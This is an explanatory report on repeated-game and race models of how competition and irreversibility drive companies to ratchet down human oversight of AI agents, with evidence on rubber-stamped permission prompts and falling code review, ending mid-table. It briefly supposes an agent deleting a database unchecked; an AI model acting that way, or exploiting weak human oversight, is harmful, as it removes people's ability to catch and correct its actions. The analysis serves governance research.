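# Multi-period race models and ratcheting declines in human oversight of AI

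## Oversight as a level that rivals revise round after round

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check its work and can correct or stop it. Companies that deploy AI choose how much oversight to pay for, and they revise that choice as tools improve, costs change and competitors move. Multi-period race models describe this repeated choice mathematically. In these models, several rivals each decide how careful to be, partly observe what the others did, and decide again. Their main use here is to study whether competition reduces precautions and, if it does, whether precautions recover once the pressure eases.

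AI agents have made this question practical. These systems carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files, running commands or moving money. An agent may delete a database before anyone checks what it is doing, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until someone reads it.

### What overseers do and what it costs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people "monitor, validate, intervene in, or override" what an automated system does. In the tightest arrangement, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. In a looser one, someone inspects a sample of the agent's results. A person can also watch the agent run and step in only when something looks wrong, which requires the authority and the technical means to halt it. These arrangements are not interchangeable. *From Language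 Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. Many companies will want a mixture, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review novel or irreversible ones.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. Even then, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), many agents will fall outside the high-risk class,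 and the Act does not clearly oblige companies that deploy a system to carry out the oversight measures its maker specifies. So for most uses of agents, companies still largely decide how much checking to do.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) distinguish between the resources that careful AI development takes and the advantage a company may lose by arriving later than a rival. Both matter when a company decides how much oversight to use, because it has to pay reviewers and work waits while they read. Gardhouse and colleagues note that close supervision also weakens the main reason for buying an agent, which is that it works alone.

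Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user's permission for individual actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company moved most subscribers to an automated check instead. Among business customers, users of the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code), though some of that gap may reflect which users chose it. The permission prompts also provided less safety than one would expect, since users approved 97% of them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt was swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught about 5%. They were working in a test environment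 and might have looked harder at their own code, but the drop over a session is consistent with fatigue.

### The oversight level and the round

The *oversight level*, h, is how much human checking a company keeps over its AI's actions. It runs from 0, where nobody checks anything, to 1, where a person reviews every consequential action. Reducing so many arrangements to one number loses a lot of detail. The main danger, as the Claude Code test shows, is that a company can assign a person to every action and still do very little checking. So h has to refer to actual review, and any measurement of it depends on what counts as review.

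Software companies offer the best evidence of this because their tools log who looked at what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold over the early-2025 baseline, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review, a generous measure of h, fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a review in which the human wrote a comment, a stricter measure, fell from about 39% to 21%.

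The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub and found that the rate of human review stayed at around 80% for pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The software company StrongDM is at the far end of the scale. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the company's instructions to its agents state that code "must not be reviewed by humans", which makes h = 0 the company's policy, at least for code review.

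Automated checks do not count towards h, however good they are. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84% as human review fell. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the same substitution inside the leading AI developers and warns that their staff may struggle to verify an oversight system made up of AI. A low h therefore shows that people do little of the checking, but not whether control is tight or absent.

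In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity to oversee, meaning the expertise, labour and tools it could use. They observe that a company may have the capacity but forgo the oversight to save time or money. The oversight level h refers to what the company achieves, so h can fall while its review capacity stays the same. A company that stops reviewing but keeps its reviewers can quickly start again.

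A *round* is one period in which each company can revise its oversight level after seeing some of what its rivals did. Its length depends on how quickly rivals learn of a change. They can see a new default setting in a public product the same day, but an unannounced change in internal review may stay hidden for months. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, rivals likewise observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. There need not be a last round. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead.

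### One round between two companies

The simplest version has two companies and a single round. Each picks an oversight level between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. Their payoffs are

u₁ = h₂ − ½h₁²  and  u₂ = h₁ − ½h₂².

This game is an illustration invented for this report, and its numbers are not based on data. Each company's payoff is its rival's oversight level minus half the square of its own. The subtracted term is the cost of the company's own checking. Because the level is squared, each increase in oversight costs more than the last. Going from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.005, while going from 0.9 to 1 costs 0.095. This is roughly how review works if a company starts with its riskiest actions and has someone read the routine ones last. A company benefits from its rival's oversight because a careful rival moves more slowly and puts less competitive pressure on everyone else. A careful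 rival is also less likely to cause an accident whose damage or political aftermath reaches the whole industry.

Company 1 cannot control h₂. Its own level appears in its payoff only as a cost, so it does best at h₁ = 0 whatever company 2 does. Company 2 reasons the same way. Both pick 0 and both earn 0. Had both picked 1, each would have earned 1 − ½ = ½. The extreme choices give these payoffs to the company choosing the row:

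| | Rival at h = 1 | Rival at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Own h = 1 | ½ | −½ |
| Own h = 0 | 1 | 0 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice, is (0, 0), even though both companies prefer another outcome that they cannot reach.

A moderate standard gets most of the benefit of the jointly best one and is much less tempting to break. If both companies sit at a common level h, each earns h − ½h², and a company that drops to 0 while its rival stays put gains an extra ½h². At h = ½, each earns ⅜, which is three quarters of the best joint result, and the gain from dropping to 0 is ⅛, compared with ½ at h = 1.

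In this game, a company has no reason of its own to check its AI, although in practice customers, courts and regulators all supply some. Suppose each unit of a company's own oversight also earned it a private benefit b, smaller than 1. Each company would then choose h = b instead of 0, but both would still be better off if both chose h = 1.

Zero oversight is each company's best choice whatever its rival does, so neither company cuts oversight because the other has. The companies can respond to each other's cuts only if they play more than once.

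### The early model and what a single choice leaves out

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal starting point. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a team that sees a rival succeed gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

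When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium balances two effects of cutting safety. Reducing its safety level s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The same cut adds a risk of ε to the wins the team would have had anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), with full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 choose s = ½, which gives an even chance of disaster. With five teams, s falls to ⅕. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster rises from ½ to ⅔, because a leader with a narrow lead chooses very little safety.

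Safety does not fall to zero in these examples, unlike in the two-company game above, because a reckless winner suffers from the disaster it causes. But both are one-shot models. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes the Armstrong model as a static game. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that a dynamic process could replace the jump to equilibrium.

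A model in which companies choose their level of oversight only once leaves out three things. The first is reaction. In repeated play, the prospect of retaliation may sustain a high level of oversight, but companies that choose once cannot respond to a rival's cut. The second is learning, since a company that chooses once never finds out how often its AI errs or whether an earlier cut did any harm. The third is irreversibility, which occurs when a choice damages the options available later. Irreversibility distinguishes a ratchet from an ordinary race to the bottom.

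### Decline, competitive decline and ratchet

People often confuse declines in oversight, competitive declines and ratchets. A decline is any fall in the oversight level h; a company may check less because its AI has become more reliable. A competitive decline is a fall that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without pressure from rivals. A *ratchet* is a process in which oversight falls more easily than it rises, so that removing the cause of a cut does not undo the cut. Competition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a ratchet. A monopolist that dismisses its reviewers can get stuck at a low level of oversight, and rivals can push each other into cuts that are just as easy to reverse.

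Armstrong and colleagues use "ratchet" differently, to describe a "persistent ratchet effect" in which each team trims its precautions a little at a time until the race reaches equilibrium. In their formula, though, safety recovers when enmity falls. With two teams and μ = 1, raising enmity from ½ to 1 lowers safety from 1 to ½, and returning enmity to ½ restores safety to 1. The proposal of Bova and colleagues relies on this reversibility. Firms would pledge part of any enormous AI profits to good causes, which lowers the effective enmity between them and raises safety in the model.

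Human review plainly declined at the software firm studied by He and colleagues, but the decline alone settles little. An internal productivity target triggered it, and nothing in the data ties that target to what competitors were doing. No one dropped the target to see whether review would recover, so the study can't distinguish a ratchet from a decline that could be reversed.

This stickiness is called *hysteresis*, which means that under the same present conditions, oversight can be high or low depending on where it was before. Suppose human review is worth 12 a year to a company and costs 10 with a trained team in place, so the company reviews. Then competition makes speed more valuable, the value of review drops to 9, and the company disbands the team. Later the pressure lifts and review is worth 12 again. But rebuilding the team would add 4 a year in hiring and training, bringing the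 cost of review to 14, so the company doesn't resume it. An identical company that had kept its team would still be reviewing, in the same market and with the same AI.

In that example the sticky part is the team. There are four main candidates for what makes a cut hard to undo:

- Reviewers leave, and those who stay lose the skill of checking through lack of practice, a process for which Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence from several fields.
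- Money already spent on automation cannot be recovered, so going back means paying for a second system while the first one still runs cheaply.
- Products and tools come to assume that nobody approves individual steps, and putting a person back means redesigning software that other companies also depend on.
- Managers, customers and regulators judge a company by what is usual, so that after a few years the old level of checking looks excessive and the new one looks normal.

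## How repeated interaction can keep oversight up

When two companies play the game only once, both choose zero oversight. Suppose instead that they play it repeatedly, see each other's oversight level after each round, and don't know of any last round. Company 1 still earns h₂ − ½h₁² in each round, but if it cuts its oversight in this round, its rival may cut oversight in the next, which would lower Company 1's payoff. How much that matters depends on the *discount factor* δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a company puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ).

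δ depends partly on impatience and partly on the chance that the game will end. Rasmusen (2005) explains in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that a constant chance of the game ending after each round works much like discounting. If a company values a dollar next round at 90 cents today, and sees a 60% chance that its market will still exist by then, its δ is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

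A known last round damages oversight far more. Both companies drop oversight to zero in that round because neither can retaliate afterward. Retaliation is then an empty threat in the round before, since oversight will fall to zero anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If everyone expects a race to be over by a certain date, the model therefore predicts zero oversight throughout, as in a single-round race, even if the date is far away.

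### Full retaliation

Suppose both companies sit at a common level h, and each knows that any cut will make the other drop to zero for good. This is *full retaliation*, which game theorists call a grim trigger. A company that stays put earns h − ½h² in every round. A company that plans to cut may as well go all the way to zero, because a small cut brings the same punishment as a large one. It earns h once, before its rival reacts, and nothing afterwards. Staying is at least as good when

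(h − ½h²)/(1 − δ) ≥ h.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and dividing by h gives 1 − ½h ≥ 1 − δ, or h ≤ 2δ. So every level up to 2δ (capped at 1) is a *self-enforcing level*, meaning that no company gains by undercutting it, given how its rival will respond. When δ is at least ½, even full oversight is self-enforcing.

The threat is credible in the narrow sense that once the rival has permanently cut oversight to zero, a company gains nothing from its own oversight, so cutting to zero is also its best choice. No other threat supports a higher common level, because a company that cuts to zero can never earn less than 0 whatever its rival does. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies the theory to labour markets and AI governance, proves a more general version of this. When nobody can push a defector's payoff below what it gets after cooperation breaks down, no other arrangement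 based on public information sustains permanent full cooperation better.

But 2δ is only an upper limit, and companies may end up below it. Two companies that both expect zero oversight forever are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. Rasmusen makes the general point using the folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour. Showing that a pattern is an equilibrium of such a game is therefore very little evidence that it will happen. Repetition makes high oversight possible, but companies also need a reason from outside the model to expect it, such as an industry standard or the level at which everyone started.

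### A response that only matches the cut

Full retaliation seems implausible for companies. If a bank checks every payment its AI agent makes and a competitor starts checking only nine in ten, the bank would probably consider checking nine in ten too, rather than stop checking altogether. This is the *matching response*, in which rivals cut oversight only as far as the company that cut first. Some AI companies' safety policies come close to it by reserving a right to relax their requirements if competitors do.

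Now add an extreme ratchet: a company can cut h but can never raise it. This leaves the ceiling under full retaliation at 2δ, because full retaliation never requires anyone to raise oversight. To find the ceiling under the matching response, start with both companies at h and let one of them cut by a small amount ε. Its own checking costs ½h², so it saves about hε this round, while its rival's level has not changed yet. From the next round on, the rival is also at h − ε. The company then loses ε per round from its rival's lower oversight and still saves hε on its own, a net loss of (1 − h)ε per round. A loss that starts next round and lasts forever is worth δ/(1 − δ) times its size per round, so the cut does not pay as long as

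h ≤ (1 − h) × δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to h ≤ δ. Larger cuts from such a level are worse still. From a level above δ, the most profitable cut goes exactly to δ, where both companies then stop.

The ceiling is lower because a small cut from the joint best, h = 1, saves a company more immediately than it loses later. A cut of 0.01 saves it almost 0.01 at once, but when both companies are at 0.99, each earns only 0.00005 less per round than at 1. The saving is roughly proportional to the size of the cut, while the later loss per round is roughly proportional to its square. Even at δ = 0.99, the future losses total only about half of the immediate saving. Full retaliation avoids this problem because every cut, however small, triggers the same large loss.

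| Discount factor δ | Highest level under full retaliation | Payoff per round there | Highest level under a matching response | Payoff per round there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

With δ = 0.4 and a common level of 0.8, staying at that level is worth 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. Under full retaliation, cutting to zero also earns 0.8, all of it in one round, so the company has no reason to cut. Under a matching response, the company can cut to 0.4 and earn 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72 this round and 0.32 in every later round. The later payoffs are worth about 0.21 today, which brings the total to 0.93, more than the 0.8 from staying. The two companies end up at 0.4, although they could have held 0.8 under full retaliation.

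The ceiling is lower because the response is mild, not because of the ratchet. If cuts were reversible and a rival answered a one-round cut with an equal one-round cut, the first company would save hε now and lose ε a round later, which again gives h ≤ δ.

The ratchet makes the threat to match a cut in oversight more credible. Rasmusen points out that tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, usually isn't credible in a reversible game. Copying a cut starts an alternation of cuts and restorations that leaves the punisher worse off than if it had ignored the first cut. If the company that cut oversight cannot restore it, its rival has no restoration to wait for and would bear the expense of keeping its own oversight higher for no benefit.

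Both ceilings rise if a company has its own reason to check its AI. If each unit of oversight brings the company a private benefit b, as in the one-round game, the same steps give ceilings of b + 2δ under full retaliation and b + δ under a matching response, again capped at 1. After a breakdown, oversight falls to b instead of zero. For example, if δ = 0.4 and customers or courts make an oversight level of 0.2 worthwhile for each company on its own, a matching response can sustain a level of 0.6.

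### Cuts that nobody meant as a challenge

So far we have assumed that every cut in oversight is deliberate and that rivals understand it. Real companies will sometimes misjudge how rivals will see a cut, or misread a cut that a rival makes. A new manager may trim a review budget without knowing that competitors watch it. Or a company may drop checks on a task because its new model almost never gets that task wrong, while its rival sees only that the checks are gone.

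When oversight can only ratchet down, companies can still punish a rival's cut but can't forgive it, because forgiving means raising oversight again. Every mistaken cut is therefore permanent. Suppose there is a 2% chance per round that one of two companies makes a mistaken cut. Under full retaliation, the chance that they are still cooperating after 34 rounds is 0.98³⁴, or about half. With five companies that each have a 2% chance per round, it falls to about half after only seven rounds.

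If the companies could restore oversight, the same mistakes would do little harm. At δ = 0.8 and h = 1, a punishment of two rounds at zero oversight is enough to deter a deliberate cut, and the companies can then return to full oversight. A company that cuts gains ½ at once but loses ½ in each of the next two rounds, a discounted loss of 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.72. With a 2% chance of a mistake per round, both companies would be at h = 1 in about 49 rounds out of 52.

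Simulations of a related game also favour forgiveness. In a revision game, players can change their planned actions at random moments before a deadline, and only the actions in place at the deadline count. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) uses a payoff exactly twice the one here and lets players make occasional mistakes. As the error rate rises, limited retaliation does increasingly well relative to the grim trigger. Wilson and Wu (2016) make a similar point about business relationships and marriages. When bad outcomes are inevitable despite everyone's best efforts, punishing someone within the relationship can be better than leaving it, because the parties can still return to cooperation. Punishment loses this advantage under a ratchet, which rules out such a return.

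Mistakes also change the comparison between the two responses. Suppose, at δ = 0.4, that each mistake lowers a company's oversight by a tenth of its current value. Under full retaliation, oversight stays at 0.8 until the first mistake, then drops to zero. Under a matching response, it starts at 0.4 and falls by a tenth of its current value with each mistake. If mistakes again happen in 2% of rounds, the average level is higher under the matching response after about 38 rounds, and after 100 rounds it is 0.33 against 0.11. (These figures ignore the small effect that expecting mistakes has on incentives.) Companies this impatient give practically no weight to round 38, so they would still prefer full retaliation, though the people whom a lapse in oversight would harm might not.

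### The mirror case: cooperation that can only rise

The ratchet could run the other way if each increase in oversight came with a binding legal commitment, so that companies could add checking but never remove it. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyses games of this kind, in which two players start from zero cooperation and, in each round, simultaneously choose levels no lower than their own previous ones. Its examples include disarmament, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild, and pollution controls that would be expensive to replace with a dirtier technology. The theory covers any continuous payoff that falls with a player's own level (h₁) and rises with the other's (h₂), subject to a mild condition on the joint payoff, and one of the worked examples uses the payoff h₂ − ½h₁².

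Irreversibility protects each player against cuts by the other, but it also removes the usual punishment, because nobody can retaliate by cutting. If a rival stops cooperating, a player can only stop raising its own level. That makes an immediate jump to full cooperation impossible. Once both players had jumped, neither would have anything left to withhold, so each would rather stay behind while the other jumped. Each increase depends on the prospect of another, and the level keeps rising without ever reaching its limit.

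How fast it can rise follows from the same kind of comparison as before. Write cₜ for the common level in round t. A player that skips the increase in round t saves ½(cₜ² − cₜ₋₁²) in that round and every later one. It forgoes the other player's next increase, cₜ₊₁ − cₜ, which would have started a round later. On the best path available to the two players, these exactly balance:

cₜ₊₁ − cₜ = (cₜ² − cₜ₋₁²)/(2δ).

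Near a level c, each step is therefore about c/δ times as large as the one before. Below δ, the steps shrink and the path can settle. Above δ, they grow, so the path would eventually pass full cooperation, which no equilibrium can do. Adding up the steps from a start at zero gives cₜ₊₁ = c₁ + cₜ²/(2δ), so the first step determines the whole path. The path settles only if the first step is at most δ/2, and with a first step of exactly δ/2 the level converges to δ.

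With δ = 0.8, the players start at 0.4 and then move to 0.50, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62. They reach 0.69 after ten rounds and approach 0.8 very slowly. If they start at 0.399 instead, they level off at 0.76.

Lockwood and Thomas prove that for smooth payoffs the limit always lies below the joint best, however patient the players are, although it gets closer as δ approaches 1. This happens for the same reason that the ceiling was lower under a matching response. Near full cooperation, a further joint increase brings almost no benefit, while skipping one's own part still avoids a first-order loss. The result depends on smoothness. If each unit of cooperation requires a constant sacrifice and brings a constant benefit up to the full level, the players approach full cooperation when the ratio of sacrifice to benefit is below δ and otherwise never start.

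The rising path and the matching response share the limit δ because in both cases a company that provides slightly less oversight loses only a similar amount of the other's. In practice, their different starting points make them very different. Two companies already at δ can stay there when oversight can only fall, but two companies that start with no oversight and can only increase it approach δ without ever reaching it.

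In an earlier version of *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (1999) let each player take back a percentage of its cooperation each round. This makes cheating more profitable but also makes punishment harsher. When the percentage is small, the harsher punishment matters more, so the players can sustain more cooperation and earn more than if they could take nothing back. A binding commitment to keep new checks may therefore work better if it includes some way to withdraw them when a rival doesn't follow.

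### Many small steps

Under a matching response, the slide in the two-company game stops at δ because the savings from cutting shrink as oversight falls. This depends on the payoff ½h². *Escalating games* (Dubovik and Parakhonyak, 2018) shows that in other games the slide can go all the way down.

The example starts with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0, defecting against a cooperator gives 2, and mutual defection gives each player −3. If defection leads to permanent mutual defection, players can sustain cooperation when the discount factor δ is at least 2/5. The example then adds a halfway action, which gives a player 1 if the other cooperates and gives each player −1 if both choose it. Suppose neither player can respond to a halfway move with full defection. A player who goes halfway then gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round,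 which deters the move only if δ is at least 1/2. Deterring the next step, from halfway to full defection, requires the same δ. So when δ is at least 2/5 but below 1/2, players can sustain cooperation without the halfway action but not with it.

In the general result, each player adopts the more aggressive of the two actions from the round before. This is the matching response with a downward ratchet, since neither player ever becomes less aggressive. For any δ below 1, however close, Dubovik and Parakhonyak construct a game with enough intermediate levels that the only equilibrium of this kind is full conflict. In their construction, being slightly more aggressive than the other player brings a disproportionately large gain, while the loss once the other player matches is only one small step. A market in which the slightly faster company wins most of the customers has this structure, so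 a company might gain by trimming a little oversight at every level, including very low ones.

Intermediate levels do not always have this effect. If costs and benefits change in proportion as players move down, the δ needed for cooperation stays the same, and a single large drop in payoffs can stop the slide at that point. The economist Thomas Schelling expected intermediate steps to help, since a player can show that it will carry out its threats by punishing the first small transgressions. Dubovik and Parakhonyak reply that small threats may be credible but too weak to deter.

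In earlier work, Friedman and Samuelson measured the size of a response differently. They found that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation if the punishment is proportional to what the deviator gained, rather than to how far it moved. For companies, this would mean responding to a rival's small cut in oversight in proportion to the business the rival won by it. This is demanding, because a company would have to know both that the rival had cut oversight and how much it had profited.

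### Judging rivals from the outside

Companies can see some of each other's oversight, such as default settings and published policies, but most checking happens inside a company's own tools. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the evidence that human review had fallen came from internal logs. A competitor without those logs would have noticed mainly that the firm was producing more code, which could also have resulted from better AI.

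Visiting a company's offices would not show whether people are really checking the AI's work either, because a person can be present and approve nearly everything, as users of Claude Code's permission prompts did. Accidents provide some evidence, but slowly. A company whose AI causes one public accident every five years on average has a 67% chance of going two years without one. If it cuts its checks and accidents become twice as frequent, the chance is still 45%.

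Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels with this problem. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. The firms can still deter cheating by agreeing on a trigger price. When the price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to collusion. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms still have to go through with these price wars, because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

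If oversight could only ratchet down, the companies could not resume cooperating after an alarm. Suppose an alarm about oversight goes off in 2% of rounds when both companies keep to level h, and in 30% of rounds when one of them is below it. After an alarm, both cut oversight to zero for good. Keeping to h is worth (h − ½h²)/(1 − 0.98δ), while a company that cuts to zero collects h per round until the alarm, which is worth h/(1 − 0.7δ). At δ = 0.4, the highest self-enforcing level falls from 0.8 under perfect observation to about 0.31. At δ = 0.8, full oversight is still just self-enforcing, but a false alarm ends it after 50 rounds on average.

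Patience thus partly makes up for poor observation, at least in this example. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive a general bound on the strength of players' incentives that depends jointly on discounting and the precision of monitoring.

Better statistics could also help. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who run a hypothesis test on each other's behaviour before they punish, much as financial auditors investigate figures that differ too much from what they expected. Gathering more data lowers the risk of a false alarm but delays the response. If a company can undercut for k rounds before its rival reacts, the ceilings fall to 2δᵏ under full retaliation and δᵏ under a matching response. At δ = 0.8, a delay of five rounds lowers them to 0.66 and 0.33.

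Noise is even more destructive when players can raise their cooperation but never lower it. *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring* (Guéron, 2015) proves that an arbitrarily small amount of smooth noise in what players observe makes gradual increases in cooperation impossible, so they stay at the one-round equilibrium forever. Cooperation seems less fragile in the laboratory. *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a repeated public goods game, in which imperfect monitoring made players less willing to reciprocate and persistently lowered group contributions. Irreversibility lowered contributions mainly in the early rounds, but it also made the initial gap between two players' contributions last. If a company waits for its rival to restore oversight first, the rival may therefore do more of the checking, and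 bear more of the cost, for a long time.

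## Race models in which everyone shares the risk of disaster

In the repeated game, a company that cuts oversight can be harmed only by its rival's response. Race models add the risk of an accident severe enough to ruin the company that caused it, or every company in the market. Fear of such an accident could restrain companies, but only if one company's caution makes the accident less likely, and that often depends on what the others do next.

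The companies in these models choose how fast to develop AI, or whether to skip precautions to move faster, but not how much people check the AI's work. Applying the results to oversight therefore requires extra assumptions.

### Safe, unsafe and conditionally safe teams

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To regulate or not*, modelled the race as a repeated game between two development teams. In each round, a safe team advances one step and pays 1 for its precautions, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The teams split a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to complete W steps wins a prize of 10,000. With s = 1.5, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe team earns 0.6. (A laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development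 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), uses the same four payoffs.)

A team that plays unsafely risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability is p for a team that is unsafe in every round and p/2 for one that is unsafe in half of them. The full model also includes a chance that an unsafe team gets caught and loses that round's income, but the calculations here set that chance to zero.

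Each player follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the other player's last move. The 100 simulated players meet in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. When two strategies compete, the one that earns more against an equal mix of both is more likely to take over.

In a short race of 100 steps, the prize is so much larger than the market income that the income can be ignored. Payoffs here are per round, in units of 10,000/W. Two safe teams earn ½ each, and two unsafe teams, which finish sooner, earn s/2 each. When an unsafe team faces a safe one, the unsafe team earns s and the safe team earns nothing. The setback multiplies every unsafe payoff by 1 − p. Teams therefore earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when ½ > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. But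 safe play spreads only when ½ > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the teams become unsafe even though all would earn more if all were safe. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team that wins. Below 33%, Han and colleagues count unsafe development as the better outcome and warn against regulating it. However, they measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public.

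Conditional safety does not help in the short race. A conditionally safe team falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so the unsafe team still takes the whole prize. Retaliation costs the unsafe team only some market income, which hardly matters.

In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth about 0.01 per step, so market income decides the outcome. An always-safe team keeps earning 0.6 against an unsafe one, and its strategy spreads only if p is above 64%. A conditionally safe team earns less than an unsafe opponent for one round, then switches to unsafe play and also earns 2. This lowers the threshold to 25% in the published model, but the model's payoffs leave out the setback risk the team takes on when it switches. Including that risk raises the threshold to 50%, since the strategy then spreads when 1 + 2(1 − p) > 4(1 − p). Reciprocity therefore still helps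 in a long race, but less than the paper reports.

In a long race, unsafe play becomes more common when a disaster also hurts the other team. If a disaster wipes out both teams' earnings, the threshold for always-safe play rises from 64% to 74%. This happens because players copy whoever earns more, and a shared disaster reduces the safe team's earnings along with the unsafe team's. In a short race, sharing the risk changes nothing, because a safe team that loses the prize has almost no other earnings at risk.

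In an earlier version of the work, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) also concluded that announcing the imminent arrival of very powerful AI could itself reduce safety, because teams that believe the race is short have less reason to care about reciprocity.

### Pacing behind a moving safety line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models firms that do plan ahead and addresses the public calls of September 2026 to pace AI development. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at which its capabilities grow. A safety line, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the line, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time. The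 hazard grows or stays the same as the gap between that firm and the line widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour:

- In the *racing profile*, both firms always develop at full speed.
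- In the *pacing profile*, firms with equal capabilities race up to the safety line and then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above the line, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses whether and when to wait for it.

Suppose that the hazard above the line is a constant λ, that both firms start on the line, and that they discount future profits at rate r. If both pace, each firm's profit grows at rate g(α − β) with no risk. Each unit of current profit is then worth

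1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profit grows at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces its expected value just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, all per year, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the hazard is below 0.1 a year, permanent joint pacing is impossible, because a joint race is worth more to each firm than pacing, and racing alone is worth at least as much as a joint race. A firm racing alone would face the same hazard as in a joint race, and its rival would be no further ahead. If the hazard is at least 0.1, full retaliation can sustain pacing, since a firm that breaks away starts a race that is worth no more to it than pacing.

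The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here. Above it, a firm with a lead gains by slowing to the safety line for a while even if its rival never slows. This cutoff is higher because a firm that slows alone loses growth at the full rate α, whereas in joint pacing the rival's slowdown offsets part of that loss.

With r = 0.3, the three regions look like this:

| Hazard per year above the line | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Profiles that are equilibria |
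|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
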